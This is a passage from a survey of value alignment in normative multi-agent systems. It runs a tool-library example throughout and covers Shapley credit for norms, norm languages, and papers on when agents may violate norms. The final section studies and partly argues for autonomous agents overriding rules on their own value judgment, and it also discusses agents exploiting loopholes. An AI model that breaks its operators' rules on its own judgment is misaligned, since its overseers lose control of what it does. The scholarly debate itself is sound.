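The product of the two grades reached an alignment of 0.66. Here the program relied more on the fine, which only evaders pay, presumably because heavy taxes on everybody would have reduced equality too much.

### Credit for individual norms

When several norms work together, it is hard to tell which of them deserves the credit. Suppose the library is considering a seven-day limit and a ban on rebooking while somebody waits, and a simulation gives these alignments with fair access:

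| Norms in force | Alignment |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 0 |
| limit only | 0.1 |
| ban only | 0 |
| both | 0.5 |

The limit alone achieves little because Maya's agent rebooks the drill every week. Without a limit, she never has to return it, so the ban alone achieves nothing.

Montes and Sierra divide the credit using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. ("Value" here means a number, not a value such as fairness.) They add the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and average the improvement that each norm brings. The limit adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The ban adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two Shapley values add up to the total improvement of 0.5.

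The promotion scores of Serramia and colleagues cannot represent this case, because the ban adds the same score to the total whether or not the library has a limit.

In the tax simulation, "removing" a norm means setting its parameters to values that would leave the society as it started: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fine.

| | For equality | For fairness | For the product |
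| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The equality column adds up to 0.61, the improvement in alignment from 0.34 at the start to 0.95 at the end. Nearly all of that improvement comes from collecting taxes. For fairness, redistribution matters as much as catching or fining evaders, which fits the explanation above.

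The 0.00 in the last column does not mean that the tax rates had no effect, because a norm that raises alignment in some combinations and lowers it in others can average zero. It would mean that only if adding a norm never reduced alignment, which Montes and Sierra found to be true of the equality norms but not of the other two sets. The column adds up to 0.83, but the improvement was 0.88, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.

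The calculation becomes expensive quickly. Four norms have 16 combinations to simulate, and twenty norms have more than a million.

### Whether two values are compatible

Montes and Sierra call a group of values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms and −0.28 under the equality norms. They conclude that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is somewhat congruent with equality.

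The second half of that claim is convincing, but the first half depends on where the scale has its zero. Before any norms applied, the evaders were spread at random, so about a fifth of them were in the poorest fifth of the population, which gives a fairness grade of −0.59. Under the equality norms about 36% of them were there, which gives −0.28. The grade is still negative, but it rose by 0.31, so the equality norms promoted fairness as measured by relative alignment. A community that reads −0.28 as harm could reject norms that had improved both equality and fairness.

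Maximising the lower of the two alignments produced 0.74 for each value. Maximising their product had already produced 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, so the change raised equality by 0.03 but lowered fairness by 0.14. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that this is not much of an improvement. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* extends the search with evolutionary algorithms that optimise for several values at once, for agents who differ from one another.

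### When a stated link is wrong

If the library's members had to state how far the seven-day limit promotes fair access, most would probably choose a high number. The promotion function would also give a high number, because returning a tool within a week is praiseworthy and keeping it longer is not. Neither number would reflect Maya's weekly rebooking, and the optimiser would use them anyway because it cannot check its inputs. Montes and Sierra make this objection in general terms when they write that Serramia and colleagues encode the support of norms for values "without further justification".

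The promotion function has a related weakness with permissions. It gives a positive score to a norm that permits a praiseworthy action, even if everybody was already free to perform it. For example, the library could raise its total by permitting members to clean the sander, which they could already do.

One advantage of stated links is that they can cover values that concern the act itself. Suppose a librarian reads members' loan histories out of curiosity and tells nobody. No booking changes and no member finds out, so a measure based on complaints or bookings would record no loss of privacy. The members could still correctly state that a ban on such reading promotes privacy. Members can also state links before their community has any records. Stated links apply to any norm that regulates an action, whereas Montes and Sierra's search needs norms with adjustable settings.

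### What a measured link depends on

A measurement relies on several assumptions instead of people's opinion of the norm. The first is the choice of proxy, the quantity that stands in for the value. In the library, the proxy was the share of requests met. When Omar gave up asking for the drill, his unmet requests disappeared and the share went up. In the tax simulation, fairness meant only that evaders were poor. The poorest group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 members are honest agents, and the measure does not reflect how they got there.

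The result also depends on the model of how agents behave. In the tax simulation, evaders always evade and everybody else always pays, even when the tax takes 79% of their wealth every round. Montes and Sierra left out agent reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to change with the make-up of the society. This is a serious limitation for open systems. Their 2021 paper describes the method as "fundamentally off-line", meaning that the search takes place before the norms apply, and states that off-line design cannot successfully regulate open systems whose members come and go. A simulation of the library would need a model of Maya's agent, which the library cannot inspect, and the seven-day limit would look excellent if that model assumed ordinary borrowers.

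Finally, someone has to decide how much weight to give each path. Sierra and colleagues weight all paths equally and acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because some events are much more likely than others. Suppose the second path (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) happens nine times in ten under both limits. The alignment of the seven-day limit then falls from 0.075 to 0.015, and its advantage over the fourteen-day limit falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Montes and Sierra's average over simulated histories accounts for likelihood, but the likelihoods come from the model of behaviour, so any error in that model affects the result twice.

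There is also no neutral way to weight the near future against the distant future. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a community might give the distant future more weight, while Montes and Sierra mention the common practice of giving it less.

A running community can avoid some of these problems by using its log. The library could use stated links to draw up a short list of norms, adopt the seven-day limit for two months and the fourteen-day limit for the next two, and compare the recorded outcomes. Nobody would have to model the agents, because the real ones would be taking part. The library would still need a good proxy, and compliance is not one, since Maya's agent has a perfect compliance record. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that existing measures for norms concentrate on compliance rates and the cost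 of enforcement, and that the field still lacks measures of how far norms promote or demote values. The library would also have to allow for the season, since demand for tools rises in spring.

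## Writing value commitments into norms

Even if the tool library has good evidence that the seven-day limit promotes fair access, its software can apply the limit without referring to fairness, and Maya's weekly rebooking still complies. To change that, the library needs a value commitment, which is a community's declared undertaking to protect or advance a value, written so that it affects what the norms require. (It is unrelated to Singh's commitments, which one agent owes to another.) A line about fair access on the library's website would not be enough, because it would not change the outcome of any booking.

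A norm language can carry a value commitment in at least five ways. The examples below use a simplified notation made up for the tool library, and they all add to this plain return norm:

```
norm return_tool
   who:   any member M who borrows a tool T
   must:  return(T) within 7 days
```

### Naming the value

The smallest addition is one line in the norm:

```
   serves:  fair_access
```

The label doesn't change Maya's duties, but it lets members find every norm that is supposed to serve fair access. Other rules can also refer to the label, for example to decide which of two conflicting norms prevails.

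The line is also a claim that may be false. *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) presents an ontology, or formal vocabulary, that can be used to record such claims. Its main concepts are norms, agents, values, outcomes and statements. The link between a norm and a value can be a statement that a particular agent makes in a particular context. Ruth could state that the seven-day limit promotes fair access, Omar could state that it does not, and the library could keep both statements.

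Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried out the vocabulary by encoding three theories described earlier: Montes and Sierra's tax simulation, Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomy, and the 2018 norm selection method of Serramia and colleagues. They could express the main concepts of all three, but the ontology language could not always do the calculations they required, such as estimating alignment from simulated histories. It also could not determine which sets of norms were free of conflicts. One reason is that the language treats a missing fact as unknown, not as false, so an empty list of conflicts does not show that there are none. They had not yet tested the ontology in a running system. For now it looks more useful for comparing claims about norms than for applying the norms.

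Writing the line takes a few seconds, so most of the work is keeping it up to date. If the library extended the loan period to a month, somebody would have to check whether the norm still served fair access, and the software would give no warning if nobody did.

### Events that promote or demote a value

A constitutive norm can make an event count as promoting or demoting a value:

```
rebook(M, T) while waiting(N, T)   counts as   demote(M, fair_access)
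```

By itself, this rule only adds an entry to the log whenever Maya rebooks the drill while Omar is waiting. To make her rebooking a violation, the return norm needs a line that refers to the new entry:

```
   must not:  demote(M, fair_access)
```

The library can now extend the prohibition without changing the norm. If Maya's agent starts booking in her partner's name, the library can add another constitutive rule that counts this as demoting fair access too.

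Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tested this kind of rule in an early experiment with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for extra points. Neufeld gave him a duty to be benevolent at all times, and two constitutive norms to define it: eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. A theorem prover derived which moves these norms forbade. A program learning to play the game received a penalty for each forbidden move, and in some tests a supervisor also blocked such moves during play. Each version then played 1,000 games on a small grid with one ghost:

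| Training | Supervisor | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| with penalties | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| with penalties | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

A program can act on a word like "benevolent" if someone defines it. With training alone, the program still ate a ghost about once in seven games. It played very badly with blocking alone, because it had never learned to win without eating ghosts.

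The duty of benevolence had the same effect as the plain ban on eating ghosts that Neufeld and others had used in earlier work, but it was easier to maintain. When Neufeld moved to a larger maze with a second, orange ghost, she extended the duty to that ghost by adding one constitutive norm.

The main drawback is that the rules can cover less than the value word implies. Pac-Man counts as benevolent as long as he eats no ghosts, and a library member could obey "must not demote fair access" by avoiding the one event listed as demoting it. Broader rules can forbid too much. If any delay to another member counted as demoting fair access, nobody could borrow anything, because every loan makes somebody else wait.

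### Ranking values to settle conflicts

Suppose that one norm, which serves fair access, requires the library to tell Omar who is late with the ladder. Another norm, which serves privacy, forbids the library to reveal what anybody has borrowed. A ranking of values can settle the conflict:

```
ranking:  privacy > fair_access > care
```

The norm that serves the higher-ranked value prevails, so Omar learns only that the ladder is late. The ranking affects the norms only when they conflict.

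Ranking the values takes less work than ranking the norms themselves. Twenty norms form 190 pairs, any of which might conflict, while the members need to agree on only one order for their three values. But the order cannot resolve a conflict between two norms that serve the same value, and it ignores how much of each value is at stake. It also gives members a reason to dispute which value a norm serves. Maya could propose that members may rebook a tool without giving reasons, call this a privacy norm, and defeat every norm that serves fair access.

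The library must also decide whether obeying the stronger norm excuses a breach of the weaker one. In Neufeld's system it does, and the agent receives no penalty. That seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. Neufeld points out that it is less suitable when the agent's own actions caused the conflict. If a booking agent could create a privacy problem whenever a tool was due, it could keep every tool without penalty.

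### Thresholds

A seven-day limit may be too strict in January, when hardly anybody wants the drill, and too generous in April. The library could make the limit depend on how well it is doing on fair access, measured here by the share of requests it met over the last four weeks:

```
   must:  return(T) within 7 days     while level(fair_access) < 0.8
   must:  return(T) within 21 days    otherwise
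```

The value now determines which duty is in force, so nobody has to amend the rulebook twice a year. However, members are somewhat less certain about what they owe. Suppose Omar takes the ladder in January, expecting to have it for three weeks. On the tenth day the level falls from 0.81 to 0.79, which shortens the limit and makes him three days late. The library can avoid this by fixing the limit when the loan starts.

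If the level hovered around 0.8, the limit would also switch back and forth from day to day. Two thresholds would prevent this. For example, the short limit could start when the level falls below 0.7 and end only when it rises above 0.85.

### Encouraging what is not obliged

Returning the drill after three days would help Omar, but it would be harsh to make this a duty. The library could encourage it instead:

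```
   encouraged:  return(T) within 3 days, if waiting(N, T)
   reward:      1 point for M when N collects T
```

A member who keeps the drill for the full seven days violates no norm. The same line without a reward would be a recommendation. A recommendation requires almost nothing from the library, and it is useful to an agent like Omar's, whose owner wants to be considerate but may not know what the other members would prefer. It would probably have no effect on an agent that only pursues its owner's convenience.

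*Towards a Distributed Platform for Normative Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Garcia-Bohigues, Cordova and colleagues, 2024) includes rewards in an extension of SPADE, a platform for building multi-agent systems in Python. Each norm has ten fields, including a reward for compliance, a penalty for violation and a flag for whether agents may violate it. An agent that joins an organisation receives a "normative backpack", a component that holds the organisation's norms. Before a regulated action, the agent checks the backpack to find out which norms apply and what the agent would gain or lose by acting.

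In their example, a taxi driver with four free seats reaches the front of the queue and finds six people waiting. Overloading the taxi would break an inviolable norm, so he drives to the back. A group of three then appears. Jumping the queue carries a penalty of 1 point, but each passenger is worth 2, so he jumps it for a net gain of 5.

The driver weighs the penalty against the benefit of breaking the norm. An agent that reasons this way treats losing a one-point reward and incurring a one-point penalty as equivalent. The two still differ for the community, because a member who passes up a reward has no violation on record and nobody has grounds for a complaint.

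The SPADE extension has no field for the value that a norm serves. It represents values as private norms that an agent imposes on itself, such as a taxi driver's rule against disclosing what customers say. Garcia-Bohigues and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before the platform fully supports reasoning about values. The extension also doesn't support obligations yet, so the library would have to write the return norm as a ban on keeping a tool for more than seven days.

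A reward, like a sanction, usually creates an obligation for another agent to carry it out, as Nieves Montes notes in a 2023 doctoral thesis also titled *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*. The library has little to give except places on the waiting list, and moving Maya up would move somebody else down. If members could use the points to get earlier bookings, those who could finish a job in three days would move ahead of those who only had weekends free.

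### The return norm with all five

The full version applies the threshold to the new prohibition and keeps the seven-day limit in force all year. It also includes a second norm that lets a member who has looked after a tool book it again at once.

```
ranking:  privacy > fair_access > care

rebook(M, T) while waiting(N, T)   counts as   demote(M, fair_access)

norm return_tool
   serves:      fair_access
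   who:         any member M who borrows a tool T
   must:        return(T) within 7 days
   must not:    demote(M, fair_access)   while level(fair_access) < 0.8
   encouraged:  return(T) within 3 days, if waiting(N, T)
   reward:      1 point for M when N collects T

norm known_hands
   serves:      care
   who:         any member M whose last loan of T ended without damage
   may:         rebook(M, T)
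```

Maya collects the drill on Monday morning. Omar has waited five weeks for it, and the library has met only five of the last ten requests. On Thursday morning, Maya's agent has the undamaged drill scanned in to earn the point for an early return, then books it again a second later.

Under the plain norm she has complied, with four days to spare. Under the full version, the program reaches a different verdict:

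1. The level of fair access is 5/10 = 0.5. This is below 0.8, so the prohibition on demoting fair access is in force.
2. Omar is waiting, so the new booking counts as demoting fair access, and `return_tool` forbids it.
3. Maya's last loan ended without damage, so `known_hands` permits the same booking.
4. The prohibition serves fair access and the permission serves care for the tools. Fair access ranks higher, so the booking is a violation.
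5. Maya returned the drill early enough for a point, but she receives it only when Omar collects the drill. If she cancels her booking and he collects it on Friday, she gets the point.

Taking out one addition at a time shows which of them the verdict depends on:

| Left out | Verdict on the booking |
| --- | --- |
| names of the values | none, because the program cannot rank the two norms |
| constitutive rule | no violation, because nothing counts as demoting fair access |
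| ranking | none, because one norm forbids the booking and the other permits it |
| threshold | violation, but the same booking would also be one in a quiet month |
| encouragement | violation, but Maya has less reason to bring the drill back early |

The violation therefore depends on the names, the constitutive rule and the ranking together. The library could have reached the same verdict on this booking by banning rebooking while somebody waits and giving that ban priority over `known_hands`. The longer version is worth writing only if the members expect more tricks like Maya's, or more conflicts between norms.

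### Norms as bounds, values as a ranking

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) combines norms and values in one model of how an agent chooses. Each norm can label an action in a given state as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Together the labels define an acceptable region (AR). This region can contain everything the norms do not forbid, or only what they expressly permit or require.

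Values work differently. Each value gives every action in every state a number, and a function Γ combines these into one overall score, v\*. The agent then takes the acceptable action with the highest score:

```
a*(s) = the action a with the highest v*(s, a)
        among the actions where (s, a) is in AR
```

If Maya finishes with the drill on Thursday, the return norm allows her to bring it back on any day up to Monday. But an agent that cares about fair access would choose Thursday because Omar is waiting.

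Sometimes no action is acceptable. A third function, θ, then looks at the norms, the values and the present state, and produces a set of rules that override some of the conflicting norms so that at least one action becomes acceptable. In the earlier conflict over the electrician's visit, Maya's drill is due back but nobody may use the lockers, which are now switched off. With made-up scores, her options are:

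| Action | Return norm | Locker norm | Fair access | Care | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leave the drill in an unlocked locker | allowed | forbidden | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| hand the drill to Omar | forbidden | allowed | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| keep the drill | forbidden | allowed | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Sileno and Zurek do not commit to one procedure for θ. A simple one compares the best action available under each possible override. Overriding the locker norm gives −0.3 at best, and overriding the return norm gives 0.5. The program therefore suspends the return norm for the day, and Maya's agent arranges for her to hand the drill to Omar. They also mention allowing an override only when the gain exceeds a critical threshold, or when a value has fallen below a minimum level.

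This function scores actions, so it does not depend on what a norm's writer put after "serves", and nobody can win a conflict by labelling a norm "privacy". However, somebody has to supply a score for every relevant action in every state, which is much more work than ranking three values.

The model also has a gap in Maya's case. Under the plain norm, rebooking is acceptable and no norms conflict, so there is no conflict for θ to resolve. Her agent picks the acceptable action with the highest score, and in an open system her software company decides how the agent scores actions. The library can influence the bounds and the rewards, but it cannot program somebody else's agent to value fair access.

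Sileno and Zurek describe turning a value into a norm by forbidding any action that scores below a minimum for that value. If rebooking scored −0.6 for fair access and the minimum were −0.3, Maya's agent could no longer rebook without violating the norm. They suggest that law often works this way, setting the least that people must do for a value and leaving the rest to them. They also warn that the conversion loses information, since the norm treats a score of −0.29 the same as a score of 1.

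An observer can usually check prescribed conduct as it happens, while the effects of an action on a value may appear late or have several possible causes. The log shows at once whether Maya has returned the drill, but it may take a month to find out whether access has become fairer. The library would partly give up this practical advantage of norms by referring to values. The model offers a partial remedy called "consolidation", which rewrites the norms so that they already include the overrides. A program can then apply them without consulting any values, but the rewritten norms no longer show the reasons for the exceptions.

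Sileno and Zurek call their formal model a sketch and have not implemented it. It is most useful for separating three tasks that the full return norm mixes: setting limits, choosing within them, and deciding which limit to set aside.

### Earlier ways of deriving norms from values

The problem of getting from a value to a rule that software can apply is more than twenty years old. The computer scientist Javier Vázquez-Salceda developed HARMONIA, a framework published in 2004, to connect the abstract norms in an institution's regulations with the concrete rules and procedures of an electronic organisation. In 2005, Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, combined it with a framework for roles and interactions to form OMNI. In OMNI, an organisation's statutes list its values, and designers work downwards from there. One of their examples is a foundation that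 runs scientific conferences:

| Level | Conference foundation | Tool library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | sharing information | fair access |
| Abstract norm | the foundation must disseminate research | members must share the tools |
| Concrete norm | it must organise a seminar, with a call for papers, reviews and sessions | borrowers must return tools within seven days |
| Rule | failing to review an assigned paper by the deadline leads to a violation | seven days without a return lead to a violation |

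An agent that cannot follow a procedure can also trace the links upwards to the norm behind it and find another way to comply. For example, if the lockers are out of order, Maya's agent could trace the scan back to the duty to share the tools and offer the drill to Omar.

In OMNI, each value has a list of norms that contribute to it. A norm contributes to a value if fulfilling it *always* leads to states that realise the value more fully than states where the norm is not fulfilled. The seven-day limit would fail this test, since Maya can fulfil it every week without making access any fairer, and so would most norms with a loophole. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also let the full list of abstract norms define what the value means in the organisation. This gives software a definite meaning, but it leaves members without a standard for criticising the list, because a member who obeys every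 norm for fair access has been fair by definition.

Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy, proposed in 2013, does not have this problem because it keeps the meaning of a value apart from its application. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three levels: values, norms and design requirements. Before moving down a level, designers choose a conception of the value, and he lists three conceptions of privacy that would lead to different software. In the library they might work out as follows:

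- If privacy means secrecy, the library should collect as little as possible and delete old loan records.
- If it means control, members should decide who can see their loans and be able to change their minds.
- If it means that information stays in its proper context, a librarian may see that Omar has the floor sander, but his neighbours may not.

Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for. The locker scanner, for example, serves the return norm, which in turn serves fair access. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, it may be left over from an older system.

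The hierarchy doesn't rank the values, but Van de Poel discusses several ways to handle conflicts between them. Designers can look for the best overall balance, set a minimum for each value, specify one of the values differently, or invent something that removes the conflict, like the numbered tickets for the library's waiting list.

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) combined the two lines of work. In an interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders turn values into norms, and norms into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs. An observation stage then checks those inputs and outputs. The box around the system is transparent, but the system inside may be opaque, so the approach suits an open community, which cannot inspect its members' agents.

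Their example is a bank whose software decides on mortgages. They distinguish fairness between the bank and the customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time. One norm for the first kind requires the bank to grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. A norm for the second might require the same decision for customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100, for loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Privacy could count as respected if customers have to reveal only what the tax agency already knows. A couple expecting a baby would then not have to tell the bank that they plan to work part-time.

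Aler Tubella and colleagues admit that each figure is open to dispute. They also show how a requirement can fit badly. A cap on mortgage interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but if that rate falls to zero, the bank can't charge any interest. A cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate would still allow interest, but it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. They propose the approach but don't implement it, and they leave a full formal language for the links to later work.

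### Vagueness and exploitation

Norms that contain value words are difficult for software to apply. Vázquez-Salceda explains in *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour* that human laws are often vague on purpose. Spanish transplant rules require an "appropriate" distribution of organs and leave the meaning to lawyers and policy makers, so the same text can cover new cases for years. Software cannot use such a rule as it stands. A designer could write "it is forbidden to discriminate on the basis of age" in a formal logic, but hardly any agent has an action called "discriminate" for the rule to forbid.

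Agents in an open system can also exploit the vagueness. If the return norm only forbade members from demoting fair access, Maya's agent could argue that weekly scans are fair because everybody has the same chance to book in the one second between scans.

The reply is that software applies grounding rules that anyone can read, such as the rule about rebooking while somebody waits, and never the value word alone. This is the main argument of Aler Tubella and colleagues. They claim only that people can see which interpretation of fairness the bank has chosen, not that they have found the right norms for mortgages. Customers who dislike the bank's interpretation can object or go to another bank.

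This answers the objection about vagueness but not the one about exploitation, because agents can also read the rules. In the full return norm, the ban on demoting fair access lapses when the library has met at least 80% of recent requests. The library had met five out of ten. Maya's agent could request fifteen paint stirrers that nobody else wants, and the library would then have met 20 of 25 requests, or 80%. The norm would then allow her next booking of the drill. If the library noticed the trick, it could fix this by measuring each tool separately.

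People can also overlook plain mistakes. In the taxi example from Garcia-Bohigues and colleagues, one norm is meant to forbid carrying more passengers than there are seats. Its published activation condition holds when the taxi has enough seats, so a program that followed it literally would forbid the legal trips and allow the illegal ones. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for give and take, described earlier, had its ratio upside down. Anybody who reads these rules closely can find the errors, which supports the reply, but both errors reached publication even though the rules were short.

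*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises the same concern about a different kind of explicit model, a network of probabilities that mediates an AI system's reasoning. People can examine, challenge and correct such a network more easily than an opaque model. But if the people responsible for it make a mistake, the error spreads unnoticed through the rest of the system, and the orderly record may give the results more authority than they deserve. For example, a log entry that reads "Omar demoted fair access" sounds like a moral finding, even if Omar only triggered a badly written rule.

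People therefore need a procedure for contesting what inspection reveals. A prompt published in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) instructs a language model to turn a management goal into a norm with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a way to enforce it and a way to appeal, using only events and evidence from a given list. An appeal process would suit the return norm too. Omar could contest a log entry by arguing that the event did not make access less fair, and the members could judge his case by the value itself rather than the rule.

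On balance, value words seem worth having in a rulebook if the software finds violations only under published grounding rules, so that members know in advance what counts as a violation. Members can then use the broader value to correct a rule that gives a bad result. Maya would keep the bookings she made before the rebooking rule existed, but she could not repeat them. An inventive agent will always be able to exploit a gap before the members close it, and the arrangement relies on members like Omar to complain.

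## Breaking a norm for the sake of its value

Members can correct a bad rule once it has caused trouble, but an agent may have to act before they can meet. Suppose Omar has borrowed the library's ladder until six on Sunday evening. That afternoon a storm tears tiles off his neighbour's roof, and rain starts coming through the bedroom ceiling. Omar could fix a tarpaulin over the hole when the wind drops, probably early on Monday. But Maya has booked the ladder from Sunday evening to paint her hallway, and the library extends a loan only when nobody is waiting. Omar's agent can tell him to take the ladder back or help him break the norm.

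### The argument for violation

Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents should be able to break norms in some cases. Their argument has four steps:

1. Norms exist to serve values.
2. Nobody can write a set of norms that foresees every situation.
3. Obeying a norm will therefore sometimes defeat the value it serves.
4. So agents in open systems need to reason about values, and to be able to violate a norm when those values require it.

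They illustrate this with a park that bans vehicles, an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The park's managers put up bollards to keep vehicles out and visitors safe. A designer could even prove that no vehicle will get in. Then a visitor has a heart attack in the middle of the park, and the ambulance cannot reach them because of the bollards that were meant to keep visitors safe.

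A written ban with a fine would leave the ambulance driver a choice, but the fine would still be a reason to stay outside. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil add that an authority can waive a penalty only if it agrees that the violation was justified. They give Gandhi and Mandela as examples of people who could not count on such agreement.

An agent still need not work out every decision from scratch. Following the philosopher R. M. Hare, Bench-Capon and Modgil treat norms as stored conclusions from earlier moral thinking, which are usually good enough. When a norm fails, the agent thinks the case through, and the community can keep the answer as an exception for next time. American law developed its exception for car searches this way.

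### The road traffic example

The most detailed example concerns the British rule that drivers keep to the left. The rule serves safety and progress (getting to one's destination). An agent is driving towards a stationary obstacle, such as a parked van, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Both cars could still stop safely.

Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil model these as the labelled transitions described earlier, with five values: the progress and safety of each driver, and the safety of pedestrians.

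| Agent | Other driver | Values demoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| continues or slows | any action | the agent's progress and safety, because it hits the van |
| stops | any action | the agent's progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows | both drivers' progress and safety, in a head-on collision |
| changes lane | stops | the other driver's progress |
| changes lane | changes lane | the other driver's progress and safety |
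| changes lane | mounts the pavement | possibly pedestrians' safety |
| mounts the pavement | any action | possibly pedestrians' safety |

The agent keeps to the left only if it continues, slows or stops. All three demote at least one value that the rule exists to promote, so the agent has a reason to consider breaking it. The main arguments are:

- **Stop**, because this keeps the agent safe. Against this, the agent gets no further.
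- **Change lane**, because this takes the agent past the van. Against this, the other driver may not stop, and both could be hurt.
- **Mount the pavement**, because this avoids both vehicles. Against this, somebody may be walking there.

An agent that ranks safety above progress accepts the objection to changing lanes, so it stops. A reckless agent that ranks progress first rejects the objection, changes lanes and relies on the other driver to be more careful. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect that most people would stop.

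If the opposite lane is empty, changing lane conflicts with none of the agent's values. Stopping still delays progress, and driving on the pavement still puts pedestrians at some risk, however small. The agent should therefore change lane whichever value it ranks higher. It can use the same reasoning to decide both that it should break the rule and which way of breaking it does the least harm.

With an oncoming car, the decision depends on what its driver will do, and a ranking of values does not include probabilities. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest either arguing about the other driver's likely behaviour or calculating expected values. Suppose a collision scores −1,000, waiting behind the van scores −1, and getting past it scores 0. Pulling out is then better than waiting only if the chance of a collision is below one in a thousand. If the agent also counts the other driver's loss, scoring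 their delay at −1, pulling out is never better.

### Deviation that an agent can justify

Amika Singh and Munindar Singh also want agents that normally respect norms but deviate when blind obedience would make things worse. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, they look in court cases for acceptable reasons to deviate. An agent might do so to protect its own interests or its client's, to act on personal values, to serve the public interest, or to protest against the norm itself.

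Having such a reason is not enough. Singh and Singh adapt a theory by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas about how people justify themselves in public, and ask whether a deviation is valid in three respects. Suppose a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision:

- **Objective:** was there evidence that a collision was about to happen?
- **Subjective:** did the car believe that it was?
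- **Practical:** in that traffic, was it wise to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock without permission. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring. Singh and Singh use another case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, to set a limit. Railway staff helped a man onto a moving train, he dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion brought down a scale on a woman further along the platform. The court did not hold the railway responsible, because its staff could not have foreseen her injury. By the same reasoning, an agent has no duty to break a norm if it could not have predicted the harm from following it.

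Court cases have an advantage over invented examples because real opponents have argued them at length, but they do not always fit. For example, the paper illustrates the public interest with the ban on smoking in aircraft, which is a norm rather than a deviation from one. Singh and Singh acknowledge that their theories and cases come from Western democracies, and that personal interest may be a weaker excuse in more collectivist cultures.

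They turn each kind of reason into a template for arguments. For a client's interest, the argument is that the agent ought to protect this interest, that deviating from the norm is one way to do so, and that the agent should therefore deviate. Anyone can challenge the argument by asking whether the deviation is valid in each of the three respects.

Whether breaking a norm is valid can depend on the reason for it. In one example, a volunteer who helps poor people apply for mortgages overstates a client's income. If the aim is to get the client a more expensive house, the loan may harm the client. If the aim is to offset the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the deviation may be valid in all three respects. That seems too generous, since the volunteer is still deceiving the bank and the client still has to make the payments.

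### Do the premises hold?

The traffic example shows how agents can use values to choose the least harmful violation, but it is poor evidence that the people who write norms cannot foresee every situation. Bench-Capon and Modgil write that drivers have to cross to the right on every journey. Something that common is easy to foresee, and a rule could let drivers pass an obstacle when the opposite lane is clear. *When and How to Violate Norms* deliberately ignores such exceptions and counts any departure from the main rule as a violation.

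The premise is still hard to deny. AI researchers spent much of the 1980s on rules such as "birds fly", which fails for penguins, injured birds and birds with their feet set in concrete. Somebody can always add another exception to the list. A community could write a single general exception, such as "unless breaking this norm would serve its value better". But an agent would have to reason about values to apply it, so the community would be conceding Bench-Capon and Modgil's point.

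The premise that norms exist to serve values needs qualification. Driving on the left is safer than driving on the right only when everybody else does it, and an agent that considers just the direct effects of one violation may overlook this. Some norms also serve values that are not worth serving. Bench-Capon and Modgil's sketch of how norms might develop in a feudal society includes the value of deference, which gives tenants a reason to hand their surplus food to the powerful. Tenants who reasoned from that value would only become more obedient.

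It also matters which value suffers when an agent obeys a norm. In the park, the ban endangers the visitors it is meant to protect. In Omar's case, the deadline serves fair access well enough, because Maya gets the ladder on time. The harm is to a neighbour's bedroom, and protecting homes is not one of the library's three values. *When and How to Violate Norms* covers both situations, since it also objects to norms that demote a value the agent prefers to the one they serve. This second ground for objecting gives agents much more freedom. An ambulance driver can appeal to a purpose the park's managers already have, while Omar has to persuade the members to care about another value as well.

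An agent can sometimes avoid a violation by interpreting the norm. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* describes the "teleological argument", by which lawyers apply a provision in a way that fits its purpose. A judge might decide that the park's ban was never meant to cover ambulances, but it would be much harder to argue that "six on Sunday" means Monday morning.

Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that somebody should be able to set a norm aside. That could be a person, and Singh and Singh suggest asking for human intervention in difficult cases. The argument for letting the agent decide is strongest when nobody with the authority to decide can answer in time.

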